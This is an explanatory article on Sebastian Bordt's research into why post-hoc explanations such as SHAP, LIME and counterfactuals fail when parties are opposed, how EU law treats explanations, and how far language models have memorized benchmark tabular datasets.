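# Sebastian Bordt on Failing Explanations and Memorization in Language Models

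## Who is Sebastian Bordt, and what does he take an explanation algorithm to be?

Sebastian Bordt is a machine learning researcher at the University of Tübingen in Germany. Banks, employers and universities use machine learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a place, and these systems are usually too large for anyone to see directly why they produced a particular result. Bordt first studied algorithms designed to explain such decisions, and he argues that these algorithms cannot protect people in a dispute with the system's owner. He has since studied how much large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have memorized of the datasets researchers use to test them.

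Bordt has master's degrees in mathematics from the Technical University of Munich (2016) and in economics from Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University (2017). From 2019 to 2023 he did a doctorate in computer science at Tübingen, mostly on explainability, under the machine learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg. He was an intern at Microsoft Research in Redmond in 2023, and stayed on with von Luxburg as a postdoctoral researcher. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, still lists him at Tübingen in a version dated 30 November 2026. Bordt now describes most of his research as empirical work on language models, with an interest in how universities can stay relevant as experiments require ever more computing power.

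Much of that work concerns pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from an enormous body of text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, a paper for a 2026 conference, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) fitted ten experiments into one training run of 210 billion tokens by altering 1.8% of the data. Five of the ten repeated earlier studies, and all five gave essentially the same results. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's internal numbers towards zero at each training step. Models trained with values above the usual 0.1 were better able to learn new tasks afterwards. In one training regime, this was true even though they predicted text worse at the end of pretraining.

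Few-shot learning means giving a language model a few solved examples in its prompt and asking it to solve a new one. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce training text verbatim. Data contamination is the presence of test data in a model's training data. Bordt has measured how much models memorize well-known datasets and how quickly they forget leaked test questions.

### Explaining a single decision

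Bordt's earlier work deals with decision functions. A decision function *f*, learned by a machine learning system, turns the features *x* of a person or object into a prediction *f(x)*. The features usually come as tabular data, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. A local post-hoc explanation is an account of the prediction for one data point. A separate algorithm produces it after training, without constraining the model.

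SHAP is a popular algorithm of this kind. It is a feature attribution, meaning that it gives each feature a score for its contribution to the prediction, and it borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a team's winnings among the players. Let *v(S)* be the average prediction when the features in a set *S* keep the person's own values and the remaining features take values drawn at random from the population. With *d* features in all, the score of feature *j* is

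$$\Phi_j(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

To score feature *j*, SHAP fixes the features one at a time in a random order, records how much the average prediction changes when *j* is fixed, and averages that change over all orders. The scores add up to the difference between this person's prediction and the population average. This is the "interventional" version of SHAP. An "observational" version draws the remaining features only from people who share the values in *S*.

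LIME, another feature attribution method, makes altered copies of the data point, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving closer copies more weight. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. A counterfactual explanation is instead a nearby input, ideally the nearest one, that would have received a different decision.

### A refused loan

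Suppose a bank grants a loan only if two yes/no features, say a steady job and a clean credit record, both equal 1. Each feature equals 1 for half of applicants, independently of the other, so a quarter of applicants get the loan. The bank refuses an applicant with neither feature, written (0,0).

For SHAP, the starting average is 1/4. Once either feature is fixed at 0, nobody gets a loan, so the average drops to 0. Fixing the job therefore changes the average by -1/4 if it comes first in the order and by 0 if it comes second. The mean of these two changes is -1/8, and by symmetry the credit record also gets -1/8.

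Changing one feature at a time suggests instead that neither feature matters, because the bank also refuses (1,0) and (0,1). The counterfactual is (1,1), since both features must change for the decision to change. The result of a LIME-style linear fit depends on how fast the weights fall with distance. If each changed feature multiplies the weight of a case by *a*, the best fit to the four possible cases gives both features the coefficient *a*/(1+*a*). This coefficient is 1/2 when all cases count equally and close to 0 when only the nearest ones count.

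All of these answers are correct, but they answer different questions, and the applicant could easily read -1/8 as a hint that fixing one of the two problems would help. The SHAP scores do not rule this out. If a second bank awarded a quarter of a point for each feature, it would also give this applicant 0, with SHAP scores of -1/8 and -1/8, but changing one feature there would raise the result.

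Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that SHAP faithfully recovers each feature's effect when the model is a generalized additive model without interactions, meaning a sum of separate functions of single features. When features interact, SHAP adds shares of their joint effects to their individual scores. In the first bank's rule, for example, each score of -1/8 is a single-feature effect of -1/4 plus half of a joint effect of +1/4.

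### Explanations as statistics

Bordt and von Luxburg (2024), in *Statistics without Interpretation*, complained that explanation algorithms are often mathematically complex and yet have no clear interpretation. With their Tübingen colleague Eric Raidl they developed the complaint into a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, start from an observation about form. An ordinary statistic, such as the mean, compresses a large dataset into a few numbers. An explanation does the same to a function. They therefore define a "statistic of a function" as a map

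$$(f,\,P,\,x)\;\longmapsto\;(s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

which takes a function *f*, a probability distribution *P* and a data point *x* and returns *k* numbers. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all fit. So do error rates and measures of fairness, which few people would call explanations. The definition sets a low bar on purpose: whether a given statistic is faithful to the model, or of use to anybody, is something its inventor still has to show.

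On this account, a useful statistic differs from an arbitrary one in having an interpretation, which means that it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relation between the two is clear. Counterfactuals have an interpretation because they formalize the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Anchors have one too. An anchor is a simple rule that covers the data point and mostly covers cases with the same label. In the loan example, "no steady job" is a perfect anchor because the bank refuses everyone it covers. Both methods also have clear limits. For example, a counterfactual for one applicant may not hold for the next.

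Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an informal idea, but Bordt and colleagues describe two arguments that come close to a proof. In a convergence argument, people formalize the idea in several independent ways and the results turn out to be equivalent. This happened with computability in the 1930s, when Turing machines, the lambda calculus and general recursive functions all defined the same class of problems. In an argument by derivation, people list properties that any acceptable formalization must have and show that only one candidate has them.

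Feature attribution methods are all meant to formalize the same idea of which features are important for a prediction. But different methods give very different scores for the same prediction, so they cannot all have captured that idea.

Disagreement among ten methods doesn't rule out that one of them is right. Defenders of SHAP can argue for it because the game-theoretic rule behind it is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. The weak point is that the axioms apply only after somebody has chosen *v*, and so decided what it means for a feature to be absent. The axioms don't settle that choice, although the interpretation depends on it. Bordt and von Luxburg had noted in their work on Shapley values that different choices lead to different scores. In the loan example, the two versions of SHAP agree only because the features are independent.

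Bordt and colleagues expect people to misread explanation methods with no settled meaning even more badly than they misread *p*-values. A *p*-value is the probability of an outcome at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that the null hypothesis is true. Scientists often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, even though the correct meaning is settled and universities teach it. Bordt and colleagues already find misreadings of explanations in the literature. Some people take a score of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant, or take a zero for a protected attribute as evidence that the model is fair. Others read attributions as causal relations in the real world.

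Bordt and colleagues advise naming the specific question that a method answers, instead of asking whether a model is "interpretable" or whether an output is an "explanation". A doctor who inspects a generalized additive model of medical risk can see whether it rates patients with pneumonia as high-risk, but needs a fairness measure to tell whether it would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in deployment. Where a statistic for some property already exists, people should use it instead of inferring the property from SHAP scores. Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single statistic will capture something as broad as trust, and they do not expect benchmarks to supply interpretations either. They point out that it would be absurd to benchmark the mean against the median on a set of representative distributions.

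Some researchers would rather redefine "interpretable" than drop the word. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) define it relative to a given user. The model must use the user's concepts in the user's sense, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in ways the user can follow. This is much more precise than the usage Bordt objects to. But even if a model meets all three conditions, users may still not know whether it treats two groups of applicants equally, so the advice to name the question still applies.

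### Should explanations resemble human reasons?

According to Bordt and colleagues, the most important rival view is that algorithmic explanations should be like the reasons people give for their own behaviour. We understand someone's decision by asking for the factors behind it, and on this view we could understand a model the same way. Researchers in human-centred explainability add that people will need explanations to trust and adopt these systems, so designers should start from the various users they have in mind.

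Bordt and colleagues answer that the likeness is superficial, and they suspect that the word "explanation" encourages people to see it. SHAP scores are at least as technical as *p*-values, and most people who work with them will need training in data science. Counterfactuals are an exception, since a lay person can understand one without help. Bordt and colleagues agree with the human-centred camp that research should begin with questions people have.

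This seems right as a description of existing methods. It is weaker as an argument about what is possible, and Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that they look more at what the field has done than at what it could be. Whether explanations help users is in any case an empirical question. Pičulin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, want higher standards for user studies and less reliance on functional evaluation.

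The evidence so far is discouraging for the rival view. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve decision quality. They propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, such as whether a doctor should order a biopsy. They also prove that an ideally rational decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction, and knows how they relate to the outcome, gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, so any benefit has to come from the limits of real people. Their standard is stricter than Bordt's, because a method could answer a clear question and still fail to improve anyone's decision.

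### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Researchers record activations, the values that the network's internal units take while it processes an input, and search them for patterns. They often use a probe, a small model trained to detect some concept from the activations. Bordt and colleagues think the analogy with statistics is even more apparent here, because these researchers literally analyse a dataset. SHAP applies one fixed procedure to all functions, whereas a mechanistic researcher looks for any procedure that helps explain one particular network. The same questions then apply to that procedure: what intuitive concept does it relate to, and what can people use it to answer? Bordt and colleagues grant that these questions already have good answers for some probes.

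*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a direct response. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis showed significant brain activity because it did not correct for the number of tests. Interpretability methods can fail in a similar way. In one demonstration, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy from a language model with random weights.

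*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts Bordt's statistical view for observational questions, meaning questions about what a network does when left alone. But many claims in the field are interventional, such as the claim that a certain component carries out a certain step. To test such a claim, a researcher has to change the component and see what follows. Even then, the result may not single out one explanation, because networks have redundant pathways and several incompatible accounts can fit equally well.

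This amends Bordt's position more than it refutes it. The effect of overwriting an activation can also be computed from a network's parameters, so slightly widening his definition would cover such experiments. But the definition gives no criterion for when the resulting number supports the causal claim. This gap matters in practice if companies or regulators rely on these methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Statisticians have begun to take an interest. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an account of a network's inner workings is complete or would generalize, and suggests borrowing regression's "variance explained", a measure of how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for.

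## Why does he argue that explanations fail when the parties are opposed?

The refused applicant in the loan example could receive several correct explanations, and the bank chooses which one she gets. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this defeats the purpose of explaining whenever the bank and the applicant have opposing interests, a situation they call an adversarial context. In a cooperative context, such as a company building a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it, everyone wants the most helpful explanation. But a bank whose customer suspects discrimination has a reason to pick an explanation she cannot contest. Job and university applicants are in much the same position as the bank's customer.

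### What explanations were meant to achieve

The paper appeared while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and some researchers were suggesting SHAP or counterfactuals to comply with European law. Bordt and his co-authors, among them the legal scholar Michèle Finck, found that the law required less than people often assumed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires organisations to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and usually lets people contest them and ask for a human to step in. But a right "to obtain an explanation" appears only in a recital, a part of the preamble that is not binding in the way the articles are. The draft AI Act would have required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "users" to interpret the output, but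 the term meant banks and employers, not applicants.

Because the texts were vague, Bordt and colleagues looked at what explanations are for. People want them in order to trust a system, to contest a decision, or to do better next time, which researchers call recourse. All three aims depend on the explanation being true. People can build trust by dealing with each other repeatedly, and an adviser whose explanations keep turning out wrong loses credibility. But an applicant may get only one explanation from a bank and have no way to test it, so the bank risks little by misleading her.

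### Is there a true reason?

Bordt and colleagues think we cannot expect an explanation algorithm to be truthful in the way courts expect witnesses to be, partly because it can use only the features in the dataset. If smoking caused a disease and the dataset included age but not smoking, the algorithm may well point to age.

More fundamentally, a complicated function has no unique "true internal reason" for its output, even within the data. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods each measure a different aspect of the function. Researchers can rule out methods that ignore the model altogether, but they have no ground truth for choosing among the reasonable ones.

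This claim is a little too strong. In the loan example, the rule "both features must equal 1" fully explains why the bank refused the applicant. But a function with dozens or hundreds of features has no uniquely correct short summary, and the rest of the argument depends only on this weaker claim.

### What the bank can choose

The bank can begin by choosing the explanation algorithm. Bordt and colleagues trained a gradient boosted tree, a model that adds up many small decision trees, to predict from 12 features whether a person earned over $50,000. The data came from Adult-Income, a dataset from the 1994 US census. They then explained the prediction for one person with LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, a counterfactual method that can also score features. The four sets of scores differed markedly. One version of SHAP gave a large score to age, while DiCE ranked capital gains first. These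 methods measure different things, so a reader might object that comparing them is unfair. Bordt and colleagues reply that this is their point, because a bank with a general duty to explain can pick whichever measurement suits it.

Even a single explanation method can leave many explanations to choose from. On German Credit, a dataset with 20 features about borrowers, a common black-box model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

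The bank also chooses the model, which can change the explanation. On German Credit, a boosted tree was right 76% of the time and logistic regression, a much simpler model, 74%. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals from the tree for a typical person on whom the two models agreed, and fewer than half of these counterfactuals also worked for logistic regression. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP scored the features differently for a patient on whom they agreed. An examiner would struggle to argue that the bank should have used the other model.

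More worryingly, on a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP scores for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same classifier trained on random labels. These are small demonstrations on standard datasets, and they don't measure how often explanations mislead people. But the supplement includes results for the first six people in each test set, so the disagreements don't depend on hand-picked cases.

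SHAP also needs a reference dataset, and here the loan example shows how much can depend on it. The applicant's two scores of -1/8 came from a comparison with the whole population. Suppose the bank compares her only with people who have no steady job, so that the first feature is always 0. Nobody in this group gets a loan. The average prediction starts at 0 and stays there whichever feature SHAP fixes, so both scores are 0. In general, if a share *p* of the reference group gets the loan, her scores are

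$$\Phi_1=\Phi_2=-\frac{p}{2}$$

The bank can therefore reduce both scores to zero without changing its rule or its decision. In Bordt and colleagues' example with two population groups, switching from one group to the whole dataset moves almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

None of this requires an outright attack, although attacks exist. Many explanation methods evaluate the model on combinations of features that hardly any real person has. A provider can change the model's output for those combinations without changing its decisions about real applicants. In 2020 Slack and colleagues used this to build biased classifiers whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless.

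### Testing the model instead

Suppose a regulator sends an examiner to check the bank's explanations. She has to find out at least whether they are related to the bank's decisions, so she needs to submit invented applicants and see the results. But if she can do that, she no longer needs the explanations. If she suspects discrimination, she can run the model on her own dataset and compare approval rates between groups. Bordt and colleagues recommend this because the bank had no interest in choosing explanations that would reveal discrimination. Access to the source code and training data would let her rule out crude manipulation, but she still couldn't tell which of two reasonable explanations was correct.

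They concede that the examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but say what matters is that she, not the bank, designs them. So their objection is largely to who controls the method. They also leave open how many legal requirements an examiner could check by querying a model, and whether she would have the staff to do it.

The argument is convincing when the concern is discrimination, which is a pattern across many decisions. It is less convincing when an applicant wants to know what to change before she applies again, because she won't learn that from a regulator's audit and usually can't query the model herself.

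Even if applicants pool the explanations they receive and check them together, they may need an impossible amount of data, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. In their paper, a local explanation consists of a region around a person and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. Auditors see the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people and estimate how often the rules fail. To do this they need several people in the same region, so in the worst case the sample must grow roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region.

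With many features, λ can be tiny. In one artificial dataset made of three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions, a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1-*d*) of the population. With 20 features, that limit is less than one person in a billion. The theorems do not cover SHAP, which specifies no region, and auditors who could choose their own queries might do better.

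### What defenders can reply

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in 2017 that counterfactuals could help people understand, contest and alter decisions without opening the black box. Their defenders can fairly reply to part of Bordt's evidence that a correctly computed counterfactual is true of the model the bank actually uses. If the bank tells an applicant that €10,000 more income would have got her the loan, it doesn't matter to her that another, equally accurate model would have refused her even with that income. The German Credit comparison shows that the choice of model is partly arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the counterfactual is false.

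But a bank can also mislead people by choosing among true statements. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou imagine a bank that favours one demographic group. It could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, and leave out that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group. DiCE lets the provider list the features that may appear in an explanation, and if the list leaves out the sensitive ones, its counterfactuals will never reveal discrimination. For one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset, Goethals and colleagues found that they could get any feature into the explanation by switching between counterfactual algorithms. An explanation chosen this way may still help an applicant get a loan next time, but it gives her no grounds to contest the decision.

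Goethals and colleagues note that an applicant may benefit from receiving several explanations, even when her interests conflict with the bank's. Legislators could also prescribe the explanation method, the measure of distance and the features the method must consider. This would remove much of the bank's freedom, but the bank could still choose among equally accurate models. The more "what if" questions the bank has to answer, the closer the applicant comes to testing the model herself, as Bordt and colleagues recommend the examiner do.

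The 2022 paper's criticism does not cover cooperative uses such as debugging and scientific discovery. Bordt and colleagues also expect much of their criticism not to apply to inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to read directly. But they knew of no research on how such models perform when the parties are opposed. They think a law demanding strong explainability for high-risk uses would rule out black-box models for them.

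### Can an honest explanation be empty?

The problems so far have come from the provider's motives, but Günther and colleagues ask what a person can learn when an honest provider computes the explanation perfectly. The person starts with a class 𝓕 of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees. The prediction at her data point *x*₀ narrows this class to 𝓕_predict, the functions that agree with the prediction. The explanation narrows it further to 𝓕_explain, the functions that would also receive the same explanation.

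Almost any explanation rules out some function, so Günther and colleagues ask for more. They draw a random sample *S* of *n* data points and consider all the combinations of predictions, or labelings, that the remaining functions could produce on it. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, it reduces this set:

$$\Pr_S\left(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\right)>0$$

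Suppose the explanation is the gradient, which is the function's slope at *x*₀ in each direction, and she knows only that the function is differentiable. Let *g* be any function with the right prediction at *x*₀ but the wrong gradient. With probability 1, none of the sampled points is exactly *x*₀, so some small ball around *x*₀ contains none of them. We can bend *g* smoothly inside the ball until it has the right gradient at *x*₀, without changing it outside. The new function fits the explanation and gives every sampled point the same prediction as *g*, so the gradient rules out no labeling of those points. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't help, because the slope can still change abruptly right next to *x*₀.

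Limiting the curvature as well does help. Consider functions on the interval from 0 to 0.5 whose slope and curvature are at most 2 in size, and suppose that *f*(0) = 0.5. If we know only this value, the function could fall with slope -2 all the way, so *f*(0.3) could be as low as 0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1. Now suppose we learn that *f*′(0) = 1. The slope can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it is at least 1 - 2*t* at point *t*, and

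$$f(0.3)\ \ge\ 0.5+\int_0^{0.3}(1-2t)\,dt\ =\ 0.5+0.3-0.09\ =\ 0.71$$

If the bank lends at scores of 0.6 or higher, an applicant at 0 now knows that reaching 0.3 would get her the loan. She can conclude this only because she knew about the limit on curvature.

Günther and colleagues find similar results for other methods. SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth but informative once depth is limited. It is uninformative even for generalized additive models built from unlimited trees, where it recovers each feature's effect exactly. This is because it gives those effects only at the applicant's own feature values, and an unlimited tree can give any output at the next value. A counterfactual from a search heuristic reveals the decision at only one point. Any finite number of uninformative explanations is still uninformative, provided, in the case of anchors, that they do not overlap.

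Some explanations are informative even for complex models. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative even for unlimited trees, because every closer point must get the same decision as the applicant, but practical algorithms don't provide this guarantee. A perfect anchor is also informative, because it fixes the decision for a whole region. The paper's first title, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, would therefore overstate the results in the version of 30 November 2026.

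The definition sets a low bar, since an explanation only has to rule out some predictions in a tiny neighbourhood. This makes the negative results strong and the positive ones weak. For trees of depth *K*, for instance, the proof establishes a restriction only when there are more data points than the maximum number of leaves, 2^*K*, which is about a million for a depth of 20. The negative results, however, concern what a person can conclude with certainty. Someone who thinks that wildly varying functions are possible but unlikely may still learn something from a gradient, a case that Günther and colleagues leave to future research.

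Bordt and his co-authors accept post-hoc explanations as heuristics for debugging and exploring data. Where people need to rely on the explanations, they propose adding information about the model, such as a limit on its complexity. In a dispute, though, somebody would have to verify that information as well.

### What the law says now

The European Union's final *AI Act*, adopted in 2024, goes further than the draft that Bordt and colleagues read. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers decisions that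 a human makes based on the system's output.

The right in Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, because the amendments that the European Union published in July 2026 do not postpone it. But they postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and most duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027, so an applicant may struggle to use the right before then. An applicant may still struggle after that date against an older system, because high-risk systems already in use by then fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

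The GDPR already applies, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted the regulation's duty to inform in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. An expert appointed by a second court wanted the firm to disclose its formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the firm's answer. As the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU had held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, so it didn't matter that the operator had refused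 her and not the credit agency.

The Court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). This requires explaining the procedure and principles but not disclosing the algorithm, according to the Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If a firm invokes a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the competing interests, as MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

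Article 86 names no method, and the judgment doesn't require SHAP, LIME or any other post-hoc algorithm, though the Court's suggestion comes close to accepting counterfactuals. A counterfactual could explain a short scoring formula almost completely, but Bordt's objection still applies to a black box because the firm chooses which changes to report. The procedure for trade secrets is closer to what he recommends because someone outside the firm examines the matter, but seeing the firm's information gives them less access than querying its model would.

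## Have language models memorized the datasets they are tested on?

The Adult-Income data that Bordt used to compare explanation methods has been on the web for decades as a plain-text CSV file. Companies train language models on web text, so the whole table, including the answers, may have been in a model's training data before a researcher tests the model on it. Bordt began studying this during his internship at Microsoft Research. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) developed tests for memorized tables and applied them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time. In a follow-up with the same main title, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) measured how memorization affects test scores and also tested several open models, whose weights anyone can download.

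### How to detect a memorized table

Bordt and colleagues distinguish three things a model may have learned. It may have learned facts about a dataset, such as its column names. It may have learned statistical patterns, for instance that people with degrees tend to earn more. Or it may have memorized the data, meaning that it contains more information about individual rows than anyone could infer from the patterns.

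Reciting rows is the strongest evidence that a model has seen them. Real tables are full of partly random values, and nobody can consistently reproduce random values without having seen them. The Diabetes dataset, for example, has a column of three-decimal scores for family history of the disease. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 all the other values in a row and asked for this one, and it was exactly right for 243 rows out of 250. Suppose that a model without access to the data had one chance in ten of guessing each score, which is generous, and that its guesses were independent. The probability of doing at least this well would be

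$$\sum_{k=243}^{250}\binom{250}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{250-k}\;\approx\;5\times10^{-231}$$

This is the feature completion test, which requires a column whose values are nearly all different. There are three others:

- In the header test, the model gets the first few rows of the file and has to continue it word for word.
- In the row completion test, it gets several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and has to write the next one.
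- In the first token test, it gets the same prompt, but only the first token of its answer counts. If the rows are in random order, a model that has never seen the file can do no better than always name the most common token.

The prompts include solved examples from other datasets, which show the model what to do without revealing anything about the table being tested. Bordt and colleagues released the tests as a free Python package, tabmemcheck.

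A clear positive result is strong evidence of memorization, though not necessarily of the whole table. A negative result proves little, because a model may have memorized a table even if the prompts fail to elicit it. The number of correct answers can also be misleading. Iris, a table of 150 flowers, contains many near-duplicate rows, so a model can get some of them right by luck. Bordt and colleagues therefore judged each case by hand.

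### What GPT-4 could recite

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six popular datasets that Bordt and colleagues tried, but only four of these were memorized throughout. GPT-4's results on the two stricter tests show the divide:

| Dataset | Next row correct | Unique value correct |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 (passenger's name) |
| Iris | 125 of 136 | no suitable column |
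| Wine | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 (malic acid) |
| Diabetes | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 (family history score) |
| Adult | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 (census weight) |
| California Housing | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 (median income) |
| FICO | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 (age of oldest credit account) |
| Spaceship Titanic | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 (passenger's name) |

Given the first few rows of Iris, GPT-4 could write out the rest of the file. With Adult and Housing, it could reproduce only the beginning, which many online tutorials print. The rows of Adult are in random order, and GPT-4 got the first token of the next row right 27% of the time, compared with 26% for always guessing the most common token.

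FICO is a table of credit records that people can download only after registering. GPT-4 could reproduce its column names but not its rows, which suggests that registration may have kept the file out of the training data. Bordt and colleagues also found no sign of memorization for four datasets that had not been freely available before 2022: Spaceship Titanic, two tables from the 2022 American Community Survey, and a small table of intensive-care patients that they compiled themselves.

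The five open models, which had 7 to 405 billion parameters, had generally memorized only the first rows of the popular datasets, with Iris as the main exception.

A model can also learn a table's statistics without being able to reproduce its rows. When Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the name and columns of the California Housing dataset, it generated rows whose correlations matched those in the real data, and only 0.1% of the generated rows were copies.

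### What memorization does to a score

To find out whether memorization raises scores, Bordt and colleagues gave the models 20 solved examples and asked for the answer to the next one, presenting every dataset in four formats. "Original" keeps the values from the file and names the dataset in the prompt. "Perturbed" changes digits to shift each number by about 1%, and replaces names and other unique identifiers. "Task" also rewords the columns and categories ("BMI" becomes "Body mass index"), rounds the numbers and omits the dataset's name. "Statistical" turns everything into standardized numbers in columns called X1, X2 and so on. Logistic regression scores almost the same in all four formats, so the problem itself hardly changes.

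On the Titanic dataset, the task is to predict whether a passenger survived. GPT-4 was right 96% of the time in the original format, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In the perturbed format, its accuracy fell to 82%, so most of its lead depended on recognizing the passengers. GPT-4 may have remembered some of them from survivor lists outside the dataset, but that would still be recall rather than prediction. Its accuracy was 80% in the task format and 65% in the statistical format, which no longer identified the columns for sex and ticket class.

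Across the five popular datasets in this experiment, GPT-4's accuracy fell by an average of 6 points from the original format to the task format. On four of the novel datasets, including FICO, the change ranged from -1 to +3 points. Bordt and colleagues write that without this check, they might have concluded that GPT-4 often beats traditional algorithms.

The losses varied widely between datasets. GPT-4 lost 16 points on Titanic, half of the total, 9 on Wine, 4 on Iris, 2 on Adult and 1 on Diabetes. It could recite the rows of Diabetes, yet it scored only 74% on that dataset in the original format, below logistic regression's 78%. So a model that has memorized a table does not always use what it memorized, perhaps because the question looks too different from the file.

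The popular and novel datasets also differ in age, size and subject, and Bordt and colleagues could not insert datasets into the training data at random, as Bordt later did with test questions. Comparing each dataset with its own reworded version removes much of the effect of these differences. But when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, both models lost about 3 points on the popular datasets, about as much as GPT-3.5, although they had memorized much less of the data. Perhaps a model benefits from having seen a table even if it cannot recite it, or perhaps the popular tables are more sensitive to rewording for some other reason. Either explanation fits the results, so the case for memorization is strongest on Titanic, where the loss is largest.

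Share prices provide a cleaner comparison, because the same series continues past the end of the training data. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the NASDAQ index for the previous 20 days and asked for the next value. Its average error was 0.07% for 2020, a year that included the pandemic crash. For 2022, after its training data ended, the error was 1.30%, slightly higher than the 1.20% from repeating the previous day's value.

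Economists have since studied this problem. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu showed that models recall exact economic figures from before their training cutoff, even when told to ignore what happened after a certain date. They argue that nobody can measure a model's forecasting skill on periods before its cutoff, because a good forecast could come from either skill or memory. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) presents a statistical test of how much a forecast's apparent success depends on memorization.

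### World knowledge and learning from examples

Memorization cannot explain why GPT-4 did reasonably well on new tables. On the 2022 census income data, it scored 78% in the original format and 77% in the task format, but only 57% in the statistical format. It apparently relied on general knowledge about how age, education and work relate to income, which is a legitimate way to make predictions.

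To see what remains without either memory or world knowledge, Bordt and colleagues created artificial problems. They drew each case *x* and a hidden vector *z* at random from a normal distribution in *d* dimensions and set the label to

$$y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x^{\top}z\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had to classify a new case using 20 labelled examples. With two features, they did about as well as logistic regression and as copying the label of the nearest example. As the number of features grew, they fell behind both methods. More examples helped GPT-4 but hardly improved GPT-3.5. With eight features and 200 examples, GPT-4 matched the nearest-example method but not logistic regression.

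A much newer model has the same weakness. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) mixed the columns of benchmark datasets at random into tables of different widths. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the tables got wider. With 16 or more columns, it usually did no better than always predicting the most common class. Garnelo and Czarnecki did not let the model use tools, and a model that can run code could fit a logistic regression.

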